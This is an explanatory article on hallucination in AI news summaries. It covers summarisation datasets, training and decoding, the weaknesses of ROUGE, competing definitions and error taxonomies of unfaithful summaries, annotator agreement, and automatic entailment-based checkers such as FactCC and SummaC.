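# Reducing hallucination in AI news summaries: training, checking and guardrails

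## How models learn to summarise news

In automatic news summarisation, a computer program writes a short text giving the main points of a news article. Today the program is usually a language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting one word after another. Such models write fluently, but they sometimes state things the article does not support, such as a wrong score, a cause nobody alleged or a place the reporter never mentioned. Researchers call this hallucination, and they call a summary faithful when the source article supports every claim in it. Hallucinations can arise while a model learns to summarise or while it writes, and attempts to reduce them act on one of those stages or on the finished text.

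### Copying and rewording

An extractive system selects passages, usually whole sentences, from the source article and joins them together. An abstractive system writes new sentences and may use words that the article doesn't. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as a compressed paraphrase. Extraction is easier because copying large chunks of an article ensures a basic level of grammar and accuracy (See, Liu and Manning, 2017, *Get To The Point*). But an extractive system cannot merge facts from different paragraphs or restate a long passage briefly, as human summarisers routinely do.

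Models can also introduce errors when they reword an article. See and colleagues gave a basic abstractive model an article reporting that Nigeria's new president, Muhammadu Buhari, was confident his administration could thwart criminals. The model wrote that the administration would be able to "destabilize nigeria's economy". They attributed the error to the model replacing the rare word "thwart" with a more common one. When they added a mechanism that let the model copy words directly from the article, most such errors disappeared, but the model also reworded much less. It copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% in summaries written by people.

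### Where the examples come from

To learn abstraction, a model needs many thousands of articles, each paired with a reference summary to imitate. Commissioning these summaries is slow. As Xu, Chen and colleagues note in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025), a freelance writer takes about fifteen minutes to write one, so a set of 312,000, the size of the best-known dataset, would take about 78,000 hours. Researchers instead looked for text on news sites that could pass for a summary.

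The best-known dataset, CNN/DailyMail, began as a reading test. For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues collected about 93,000 CNN and 220,000 Daily Mail articles published between 2007 and 2015. Both sites accompanied their articles with a few bullet points. The team blanked out one name at a time in these bullets to make about a million fill-in-the-blank questions. Nallapati and colleagues then turned the material into a summarisation dataset, using the bullets as reference summaries. *Newsroom* (2018), a paper on a rival dataset, reports that most later users join the bullets into one text and that the bullets rely heavily on wording copied from the article.

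That leaning was the reason for XSum, short for "extreme summarization". In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) took 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each of which opened with a professionally written introductory sentence. They used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source.

*Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for a different task, writing one summary of several articles. It pairs 56,216 summaries by the editors of newser.com with the two to ten articles that each summary cited. More than half of the training examples have just two sources. The sources overlap but also contain different information. Of three articles on the arrest of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou, for example, one reported the extradition request and another the Chinese government's response, and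 the summary had to include both.

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Multi-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | Bullet-point highlights | Opening sentence of the article | Editor's digest of 2–10 articles |
| Pairs for training / validation / testing | 287,226 / 13,368 / 11,490 | 204,045 / 11,332 / 11,334 | 44,972 / 5,622 / 5,622 |
| Average source length in words | about 780 | 431 | 2,103 |
| Average summary length in words | 56 | 23 | 264 |
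| Two-word sequences in the summary that the source lacks | 57% | 83% | 57% |

The last row roughly measures abstractiveness, which explains why XSum became the standard hard case and why the same model can behave quite differently on the two single-article datasets.

### Training on pairs

Fine-tuning starts from a model that its developers have already trained on a large quantity of general text, such as BART or PEGASUS, and continues the training on article–summary pairs. One XSum reference reports that two people died when a light aircraft made "an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal". The model receives the body of the article. It then works through the reference from left to right. At each position it has the article and all the earlier words of the reference, and it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The training program looks up the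 probability that the model gave to the word that really comes next and charges a penalty, or loss, equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. Averaged over the T words of the reference, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t^* \mid w_1^*,\dots,w_{t-1}^*,\text{article})$$

where $w_t^*$ is the reference word at position t. If the model gave "Portugal" a probability of 0.6, that word costs 0.51. At a probability of 0.01 it costs 4.6. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly, in whatever direction lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch of pairs. See and colleagues ran their basic model through the whole training set about 33 times.

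The formula has no term for whether the article supports a word. The loss depends only on the probability of the reference word, so it is the same whether the model puts the rest of its probability on "Lisbon" or "Peru". XSum references often contain details that the article lacks, and the model can lower its loss on these only by learning to supply such details.

A second weakness is that during training the model always continues from the correct earlier words, but in use it continues from its own, including any mistakes. The difference was visible in See and colleagues' model, which calculated at each step how much weight to put on generating a word and how much on copying one from the article. The weight on generating averaged 0.53 by the end of training but only 0.17 on test articles, where the model had no reference summary to guide it and mostly copied.

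### From probabilities to text

A trained model produces probabilities for the next word, and a decoding procedure uses them to build a summary. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at every step. It gives the same output each time, which is why Xu and colleagues chose it for their tests. Beam search extends several partial summaries in parallel and keeps those with the highest total probability; See and colleagues kept four. Sampling draws the next word at random according to the probabilities, and a temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. All of these procedures favour wording to which the model assigns high probability, which can include false statements.

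### Scoring by word overlap

Researchers usually score the resulting summaries with *ROUGE* (2004), a software package that counts the units of text a machine summary shares with a human one. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both summaries in the same order, even if other words come between them. Papers mostly report an F1 score, which combines the share of the machine summary found in the human one with the share of the human summary found in the machine one. ROUGE was still the dominant measure in 2021. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, found that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences that year used ROUGE, and 69% used nothing else.

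Word overlap can reward a false summary because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 21-word summary reporting that Scotland's renewable energy output increased by 45% in the first quarter compared with a year earlier. If "increased" is changed to "decreased", 20 of the 21 words still match the original, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.95. A truthful rewording, "Scottish green power generation rose 45% year on year between January and March", scores about 0.18.

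Gabriel and colleagues also inserted up to three factual errors into each of 500 XSum reference summaries and scored the results against the source articles. False names lowered ROUGE-1 slightly, but other kinds of error raised it, from 10.61 for the unaltered summaries to 10.92 for those with three errors (on a scale of 0 to 100). ROUGE-2 fell, as it should, but only from 2.56 to 2.52, which is too small a difference to identify a false summary.

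The same property gives good paraphrases low scores. For one CNN story, the reference summary reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". See and colleagues observed that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a valid alternative but would score zero. Copying from the article is a safer way to get a high score. On CNN/DailyMail, taking the first three sentences of each article earned a ROUGE-1 of 40.3, compared with 39.5 for See and colleagues' best model. BERTScore, a later measure, compares the meanings of words using a language model's internal representations, so it gives more credit for synonyms. But it still compares a summary with a reference, and *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) describes both it and ROUGE as unable to detect hallucinations.

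### Models that summarise on request

Until about 2022, the standard way to build a news summariser was to fine-tune a model on one of these datasets. Large language models made that step optional. They have usually had instruction tuning, which is further training on many different tasks phrased as requests, so they can summarise an article when prompted.

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) collected 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC and showed readers summaries by three systems: an instruction-tuned GPT-3; BRIO, a fine-tuned model with the best reported scores of the time; and T0, a model trained on many tasks, including some standard summarisation datasets. A majority of readers preferred GPT-3's summary for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones, though all three readers of an article agreed on GPT-3 less than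 30% of the time. Yet on the standard test sets GPT-3 scored more than 7 ROUGE-L points below BRIO. The XSum version of BRIO had been trained on articles without their opening sentences, and when Goyal and colleagues gave it complete articles, about 30% of its outputs were very poor.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tested ten large models in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* and had annotators judge, among other things, whether each summary was faithful. On XSum articles, the best instruction-tuned GPT-3 scored 0.97, while two fine-tuned models, BRIO and PEGASUS, scored 0.58 and 0.57. The dataset's own reference summaries scored 0.37. On CNN/DailyMail the gap between models nearly disappeared, with GPT-3 at 0.99, BRIO at 0.94 and PEGASUS at 0.97. Instruction tuning mattered more than size. A small instruction-tuned model scored higher on coherence and relevance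 than a model without instruction tuning that was listed at 500 times its size.

When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum articles with their reference summaries in the prompt, the faithfulness of the best model fell from 0.97 to 0.77. Adding CNN/DailyMail examples instead lowered it by 0.01. The model was the same in each case, so the XSum examples caused the drop, and fine-tuning is blamed for some of the unfaithfulness that XSum causes. Zhang and colleagues left open whether fine-tuned or prompted models would do better with good data. ROUGE did not help answer this, because a higher ROUGE-L score went with somewhat lower faithfulness across the systems they ranked on XSum.

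Those GPT-3 models are obsolete, but later results mostly point in the same direction. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated News Article Summarization* (2025), fine-tuned models scored well on coherence and consistency but trailed the best prompted models on relevance. Instructed models also hallucinate. *Improving Factual Consistency of News Summarization by Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Fan and colleagues, 2024) found that they made fewer silly mistakes than models of BART's generation but more subtle ones, such as imposing a cause-and-effect link on the facts.

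### What the datasets are still for

Publishers still fine-tune models when they want a cheap model or a particular style. BBC R&D's *Accuracy, trust, and style* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model under development for rewriting, headlines, tagging and summarisation. The stated reasons are that commercial models can be costly at scale and often miss BBC style. Danijela Horak, the unit's head of AI research, had told Fortune in 2024 that her team had been fine-tuning an open-source model on proprietary data for "a very long time". The BBC uses both prompting and fine-tuning. According to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025), journalists in one pilot produce bullet-point summaries with a single approved prompt and edit every one, while a second pilot uses a BBC-trained model to put partners' reports into house style. Goyal and colleagues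 had earlier suggested that a fine-tuned system might well beat a prompted one if its builders first collected a large set of summaries they wanted to emulate.

Researchers also use the public datasets to test training methods. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) fine-tunes BART on XSum and CNN/DailyMail to compare variants of LoRA, a technique that freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. In *PARALLEL* (2026), ordinary LoRA training raised ROUGE-1 from 0.20 to 0.37 on XSum and from 0.31 to 0.40 on CNN/DailyMail. Gains like these show that the model writes more like the reference summaries. They aren't evidence that it has become more faithful to the articles, and on XSum there is reason to worry that it has become less faithful.

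Small general-purpose models may not need the extra training. Xu and colleagues tested 19 models of under four billion parameters, small enough for a phone or laptop, on 2,000 news articles, and the best of them performed nearly as well as models with 70 billion. A version of PEGASUS fine-tuned for summarisation did worse than several of them. That comparison is a little unfair to PEGASUS, because Xu and colleagues had replaced the datasets' reference summaries with ones written by two large language models, and a general-purpose model is more likely to write in that style. They also found that instruction tuning helped some model families a lot and others hardly at all, so the 2023 finding does not hold consistently for small models.

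The datasets are also used to train checkers, which are programs that estimate whether an article supports a summary. Two early checkers, FactCC and DAE, were trained with reference summaries as examples of correct text. The datasets are also used for testing, including on models that were not fine-tuned on them. *BLooP* (2026), for example, uses CNN/DailyMail and Multi-News to test a new decoding method on untuned Llama and Gemma models. However, the articles are old and public, so they may have been in a model's general training data. To guard against this, Xu and colleagues added 500 BBC articles from early 2024 to the 1,500 they drew from older collections.

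## What counts as a hallucination in a news summary

Counting hallucinations requires a definition, and researchers use several. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compares the definitions in a series of papers. Some cover any factual error, while others cover only content that is unfaithful to a source. A short invented article shows where the definitions differ.

> Four people were taken to hospital after a fire at a Harlow Foods warehouse in Leeds on Tuesday night. Police are questioning a 34-year-old man. The company said up to 60 jobs could be at risk.

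Suppose four models summarise it as follows:

- A: A man has been arrested.
- B: Harlow Foods is to cut 60 jobs.
- C: Four people in West Yorkshire were taken to hospital.
- D: Four people were taken to hospital after a fire in Leeds.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness depends only on the article, whereas a summary is factual if every claim in it is true, whatever the article says. Summary C is factual but not faithful. Leeds is in West Yorkshire, as it says, but the article doesn't mention this. If the reporter got the day wrong and the fire broke out on Monday night, a summary that repeats "Tuesday" from the article is faithful but false. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example of a true but unfaithful summary: if a passage says that water has a smell, a summary that says water is odourless is a hallucination.

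Papers don't use "factuality" and "faithfulness" consistently. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses "factuality" to mean consistency with the source article alone, which most other researchers call faithfulness.

A claim is usually counted as supported if the article entails it, meaning that anyone who accepts the article must also accept the claim. Claim D passes this test. Claim A fails because police in England can question someone who comes in voluntarily, without arresting him. Claim B fails because the company's warning is consistent with cutting ten jobs or none. Claim C also fails, unless the reader may use knowledge of geography that isn't in the article.

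### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which combine material from the article wrongly, and extrinsic ones, which add material that isn't in the article. One of their test articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It named Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One model wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic hallucination, since the article mentions both Khan and the office but the model combined them wrongly. Another model called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article.

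Extrinsic content can be true. A third model correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. Maynez and colleagues call a true addition like this a factual hallucination.

By these definitions, B is intrinsic because it turns the company's warning into a decision, and C is extrinsic and factual. A is less clear-cut, but extrinsic fits better because an arrest is compatible with everything in the article but isn't mentioned there. An annotator might instead call A intrinsic, seeing it as a distorted account of the questioning.

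### The FRANK error types

Pagnoni and colleagues wanted labels that would show which part of a sentence was wrong. They drew on frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes an event as a predicate (roughly, the verb), its main participants and its circumstances, such as time and place. They defined one error type for each of these parts, two for the connections between statements, and two for statements that nobody can check against the article.

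| Type | What is wrong | Example for the Leeds article |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb or relation | Police are searching for a 34-year-old man. |
| Entity | A main participant, or a detail about one | Police are questioning a 60-year-old man. |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner or degree of certainty | The fire broke out on Monday night. |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing, or to nothing | Four people were taken to hospital. Police are questioning them. |
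| Discourse link | The order or cause that connects two statements | The fire broke out after the company said jobs were at risk. |
| Out of article | Information that the article lacks | The fire started in a cold store. |
| Grammatical | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | The warehouse taken have been questioning. |

A is a relation error if "arrested" replaces "questioning", and an out-of-article error otherwise. B is a circumstance error, since that type includes treating a possibility as a certainty. C is an out-of-article error.

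Three people annotated each sentence of 2,250 summaries with these types. The most common errors were entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail, and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum. Only about 1% of errors fitted none of the seven types.

The mix of error types has changed since then. *FRSUM* (2022) merged the coreference, link and grammatical types into "other" because they seldom appeared in the summaries its annotators read. Current models produce garbled sentences even less often, but link errors deserve attention again. Feng and colleagues noticed imposed cause and effect in summaries by large language models. This is a link error, and it can occur in fluent prose.

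### Labels for borderline cases

For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues collected summaries by ten large language models and kept mostly difficult ones, on which automatic detectors disagreed and mostly scored close to chance. Annotators gave each suspect part of a summary one of three labels. It is *questionable* if people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination. It is *benign* if it is clearly a hallucination but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. Every other clear hallucination is *unwanted*. Unwanted content is intrinsic if it contradicts the source text, and extrinsic if it is untrue and the source neither supports nor implies it.

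FaithBench's labels depend partly on whether content is true, so "extrinsic" is narrower here than it was for Maynez and colleagues. They would call the correct date of 2016 extrinsic, but under FaithBench's labels it is benign. The definition also affects how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of these difficult summaries, which tied it for third best of the ten models. With questionable and benign content included, its rate was 83% and it ranked seventh, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from second to first.

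Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, object that these labels are too vague to apply consistently. One FaithBench passage described the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary gave the year as 2014. Every annotator marked the sentence as consistent with the passage, although one has to look up when the 46th prize took place. For their own dataset, VeriGray, Ding and colleagues defined the labels by entailment. With $D$ for the article, $E$ for knowledge of the world, $s$ for a sentence of the summary and $\models$ for "entails", the main ones are:

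- Supported: $D \models s$
- Contradicting: $D \models \neg s$
- Out-Dependent: $D \not\models s$, but $D \cup E \models s$
- Fabricated: $D \not\models s$, $D \not\models \neg s$ and $D \cup E \not\models s$

$E$ leaves out knowledge of the language itself, so a synonym doesn't count as outside information. If a sentence has two plausible readings that would receive different labels, annotators mark it as ambiguous. The four Leeds summaries come out like this:

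| Summary | Maynez and colleagues | FRANK | FaithBench | VeriGray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: man arrested | Extrinsic | Relation, or out of article | Unwanted, or questionable | Fabricated |
| B: 60 jobs cut | Intrinsic | Circumstance | Unwanted | Fabricated, or contradicting |
| C: West Yorkshire | Extrinsic, factual | Out of article | Benign | Out-Dependent |
| D: questioning omitted | Faithful | No error | Consistent | Supported |

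The labels for A assume that there is no other evidence of an arrest. If police had arrested the man, the addition in A would be true, and an annotator who knew this might call it benign. Annotators disagree about whether "is to cut" in B contradicts "could be at risk" or only goes beyond it.

### When the article is wrong

News articles sometimes contradict the facts, though Ding and colleagues assume they don't. Suppose the site corrects "four people" to "three people" on Wednesday morning. A summary written on Tuesday night was faithful to the article at the time, but it is false and no longer matches the corrected text. A model that had written "three" on Tuesday would have been correct but unfaithful to its source.

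A correct number counts as a hallucination when the article gives a different one, because a summariser that silently overrides the reporter will also do so when its own information is wrong, and the reader can't tell the two cases apart. The drawback is that a summary is faithful only to a particular version of an article, so the publisher has to check it again after each correction. *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) tries to anticipate such changes when a model answers questions about the news. One of its prompts includes a high, medium or low estimate of the chance that a sentence will need a factual update, and instructs the model to say that it lacks the latest information if its answer is likely to go out of date.

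### Quotations

Ding and colleagues treat a quotation with a clear source as reliable, so a summary may state its content as fact. If the source is anonymous, the summary must keep the uncertainty. Under this rule, "Up to 60 jobs could be at risk" is faithful even though it drops "the company said". A news editor might well disagree, since the company, Harlow Foods, has an interest in what people believe about its jobs.

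Altering the words inside quotation marks is a different error. Suppose a summary reports that Harlow Foods said "60 jobs may go". The meaning is fairly close to the article's, but the quotation marks indicate that the company used those exact words, which nothing in the article supports. A test that compares only meanings could easily miss the change, but a simple check of the quoted words against the article would catch it.

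### Omission and emphasis

D passes every test in the table but reads like a report of an accident. The article raises the possibility of a crime without alleging one.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, built a test for this kind of problem in news previews, which consist of a headline and an image. A language model writes down what a reader would understand from the preview alone, and then from the full article. The preview is misleading if the two accounts differ substantially on the nature or implications of the event. In their opening example, a preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article is largely about public concern that aggressive operations were affecting ordinary immigrants. Across their 6,000 previews, misleading impressions usually came from a local gap, such as missing background, and less often from reframing the whole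 story. By this test D is probably misleading. But any one-sentence summary has to leave something out, and two sensible editors could disagree about whether the questioning was essential.

Emphasis can mislead in the same way. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) measured framing (selective emphasis and omission) in 27 models' summaries of XSum articles. The models' summaries often showed more framing than the human-written references, and framing was more common in science and public health stories.

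*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the standard categories relate a text only to a reference and leave out the reader. A false detail gets the same label whether the reader notices and discounts it or acts on it. That criticism is fair, but extending the word "hallucination" to cover omissions would not help much, because D contains no unsupported claim for a checker to find. Omission needs a separate measure that starts from the article and looks for what the summary lacks.

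### Should true background be allowed?

A strict definition of hallucination counts anything that goes beyond the article, while a permissive one allows additions that are true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, argue for the permissive view, citing an article about asylum seekers that gave only the name "Mr Juncker". In its summary, the model BART called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name were correct and would help a reader who didn't know who Juncker was.

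Maynez and colleagues also favour allowing true background, while acknowledging that "there is no consensus in the research community". They point out that people draw on what they know when they summarise, and that a sports report is better if its writer understands the game. Journalists do this constantly, for example by writing "President Obama" when summarising an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president separately.

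Models' additions, however, are often false. Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations in their models' XSum summaries were wrong. Cao and colleagues, also using XSum, found that 441 of the 862 names, places, dates and numbers that BART had added from outside the article were correct, or about half. Part of the gap comes from the method. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, so one wrong word was enough to make a summary false, and they counted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed. BART was also a newer model. But a newsroom could hardly accept additions that were wrong half the time. Current models surely do better, but their accuracy would have to be very high before an editor could stop checking.

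True additions can also go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, so a model that learned his title from earlier articles could wrongly add it to a summary of a story about him today. Cao and colleagues found signs that much of the knowledge behind BART's correct additions came from the XSum training articles, the last of which date from 2017, so the risk is realistic. If the article gives an outdated title, a summary that repeats it is faithful, and the mistake is the reporter's.

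Somebody therefore has to check each addition against an outside source. Ding and colleagues' annotators searched the web and recorded a reliable page for every Out-Dependent sentence. Cao and colleagues' annotators sometimes found no evidence online for or against an addition, and marked it as non-factual. An editor applying the strict rule needs only the article. A true addition can also be unsuitable for publication. If the man in Leeds had a previous conviction, for example, mentioning it might prejudice a trial.

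The strict rule also has a serious weakness, because nobody can read an article without background knowledge. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a football story in which a statement is supported only if the reader knows that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same team. In Ding and colleagues' golf example, a summary turns a player's green jackets into Masters titles, which golf fans would regard as a paraphrase but other people would regard as new information.

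The strict rule also counts many harmless sentences as hallucinations. In VeriGray, which contains 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models, about 15% contradicted the source or were fabricated, and another 9% were Out-Dependent. In GPT-5's summaries, 6% of sentences were unfaithful, while a larger harmless share, 16%, were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. Counting all of these as hallucinations would raise GPT-5's rate from 6% to about 22%.

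The best compromise is probably to apply the strict rule and report true additions separately, as Ding and colleagues do. An editor could then allow added geography, as in C, but not added job titles. A hallucination rate published without this breakdown is hard to interpret.

### How often annotators disagree

Even with a written definition, people often label the same summary differently. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

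| Study | What annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Whether each word is faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic | 0.67–0.73 |
| Maynez and colleagues | Whether a summary with a hallucination is true | 0.88–0.91 |
| Cao and colleagues | Whether a name or number is hallucinated, and if so whether it is true | 0.81 |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Whether a sentence contains an error | 0.58 |
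| Pagnoni and colleagues | Which type of error it is | 0.39 |
| Bao and colleagues | Consistent or unwanted | 0.75 |
| Bao and colleagues | Consistent or benign, questionable, or unwanted | 0.58 |

The studies used different texts and units, so small differences between their agreement figures mean little. Within a study, agreement falls as the labels get finer. Maynez and colleagues' annotators agreed more about truth than about faithfulness, perhaps because they could look up the truth. The FaithBench figures overstate agreement because they were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences. When the annotators worked independently, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, even though most of them were specialists in hallucination detection.

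People sometimes disagree about whether a summary is faithful because its wording is ambiguous. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) discusses a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is unfaithful if this means that Trump commented on both subjects, but faithful if it means that Merkel spoke after his comments and after Brexit. In a set of meeting summaries, linguists and expert reviewers found such ambiguities in 131 of 770 sentences.

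Seo and colleagues looked for problems in 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They used language models to pick out 344 suspicious items for people to inspect. Two annotators initially agreed on only 52% of these. After a second round, the team concluded that 9.1% of all 1,749 items were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label.

Annotators can also agree with one another and still not apply the definition, under which a summary is unfaithful if even one of its sentences is. A summary of the Leeds article might read: "Four people were taken to hospital after a fire in Leeds. Police are questioning a man. Harlow Foods is to cut 60 jobs." The last sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but an annotator who has just confirmed the first two may mark it as faithful.

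In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found that people sometimes pass a summary that contains an unfaithful sentence. They had five language models score individual sentences in four benchmarks, then compared the scores with people's labels for whole summaries. For all five models, the human labels on two of the benchmarks tracked the average sentence score more closely than the lowest. The pattern was weaker on the other two. They also reviewed summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 were unfaithful. Researchers use human labels like these to rank automatic checkers, so a checker that passes summaries with an isolated error can outrank one that follows the definition.

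## How automatic checkers decide whether an article supports a summary

People are slow at checking summaries and often disagree, so researchers also use automatic checkers. A checker scores how well the article supports a summary and, unlike ROUGE, needs no reference summary. The simplest kind lists the names in the summary and flags any that the article lacks. It would catch "Nigel Goldsmith" but pass "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", because the article mentions both Khan and London. Better checkers compare what the sentences mean. Most test for entailment, compare answers to questions, or have a large language model judge the summary.

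### Training on deliberate mistakes

Entailment checkers grew out of natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two short texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The large datasets for this task contained mostly pairs of single sentences, and one of the best known, SNLI, was based on image captions. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained models on standard datasets and tested them on news summaries, where the models did little better than chance.

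A better training set would contain faithful and unfaithful summary sentences, but labelling enough of them by hand would have cost too much. Kryściński and colleagues generated the examples automatically. Their program picks a random sentence from a CNN/DailyMail article and labels it consistent, since an article supports its own sentences. It also paraphrases the sentence by translating it into another language and back, and gives the paraphrase the same label. The program then corrupts these sentences and labels the results inconsistent. It can swap names, pronouns or numbers, so that police in the Leeds article are questioning a 60-year-old man, or insert a negation, so that they are not questioning anyone. Finally, it deletes or repeats a few words at random, because summarisers of that period sometimes produced garbled text.

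This gave about a million examples, split almost equally between the two labels. The team used them to fine-tune BERT, an early language model, to read a whole article and one summary sentence and decide whether they were consistent. They called the fine-tuned model FactCC.

The program also recorded where each sentence came from and which words it had changed, so a second version, FactCCX, could learn to highlight the relevant words. In one article, a publicist, Angela Moore, said that the blues musician B.B. King was back home with his grandchildren. A summariser wrote that Moore was back home "enjoying time with his grandchildren", and FactCCX correctly rejected the sentence. People who saw the highlights checked summaries 21% faster than people who didn't. They also agreed with one another more often, though agreement was still low.

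FactCC is limited by the kinds of mistake in its training examples. The replacement names and numbers all come from the same article, so the examples include distorted facts but no invented people or places. None of the corruptions turns a possibility into a decision, as summary B does with the 60 jobs. Some corruptions are too silly to be useful. One swap changed "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" to "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's own mistakes involved errors of common sense, which people spot easily but are hard to generate with a rule.

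### Comparing sentence with sentence

*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) uses ordinary inference models but applies them to pairs of sentences instead of whole texts. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence. When the model compared the texts one sentence at a time, the highest score for that last sentence was 0.04.

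SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the model on every pair. Let $E_{ij}$ be the probability that article sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$. For a summary of $N$ sentences, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i E_{ij}$$

For each summary sentence, the formula keeps the score of the article sentence that supports it best. It then averages these scores over the summary. The Leeds article has three sentences, and summaries B and D have one each. With illustrative probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

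| Article sentence | B: Harlow Foods is to cut 60 jobs. | D: Four people were taken to hospital after a fire in Leeds. |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four people were taken to hospital after a fire at a Harlow Foods warehouse in Leeds on Tuesday night. | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 2. Police are questioning a 34-year-old man. | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 3. The company said up to 60 jobs could be at risk. | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| **Highest score** | **0.12** | **0.98** |

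Scored separately, B gets 0.12 and D gets 0.98, as they should. But a summary containing both would average 0.55. Adding "Police are questioning a man", which might score 0.97, would raise the average to 0.69 even though the false sentence is still there. Averaging can therefore hide an isolated error. Using the lowest sentence score instead would follow the definition of faithfulness, but one mistake by the inference model could then give a faithful summary a low score.

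The formula can also give a low score to a faithful claim that depends on two article sentences. "Harlow Foods said up to 60 jobs could be at risk" is faithful, but sentence 3 mentions only "the company", and sentence 1, which names Harlow Foods, doesn't mention jobs. If the claim scores 0.02 against sentence 1 and 0.35 against sentence 3, its final score is 0.35, even though the two sentences together support it. B's low score may partly have the same cause, since sentence 3 doesn't identify the company.

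Laban and colleagues anticipated this problem and tried splitting articles into larger blocks. Blocks of two sentences worked about as well as single sentences. But their blocks don't overlap, so the Leeds article would become one block with sentences 1–2 and another with sentence 3, which would still separate the two sentences needed to support the claim.

A second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the scores of all the article sentences instead of only the highest. For each summary sentence, it counts how many article sentences fall into each of 50 score ranges, then combines the counts using weights learned from 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. It was more accurate than the first version on the SummaC benchmark, but its low scores were harder to trace to a particular article sentence.

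### Larger chunks and harder examples

Later checkers again used longer stretches of an article, with models trained on text of that length. AlignScore divides the article into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and scores each summary sentence against each chunk. Like SummaC, it then takes the highest score for each sentence and averages those scores. The Leeds article fits into one chunk, so AlignScore can use sentences 1 and 3 together. In a long article, two related sentences could still be in different chunks.

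AlignScore's training data was also much broader. Its developers assembled 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including paraphrasing, fact verification and question answering, as Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) describe in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*. To reuse a reading-comprehension question, the developers had a model rewrite the question and its answer as a statement, and treated the passage as the article. Many of the datasets contained no wrong answers, so another model generated some by guessing the answer while the correct one was masked. Some of the guesses were right, so some supported statements were labelled "unsupported". Wang, Kulkarni and Qi removed many of these examples, along with other poor data, and trained a better checker on about a tenth of the data.

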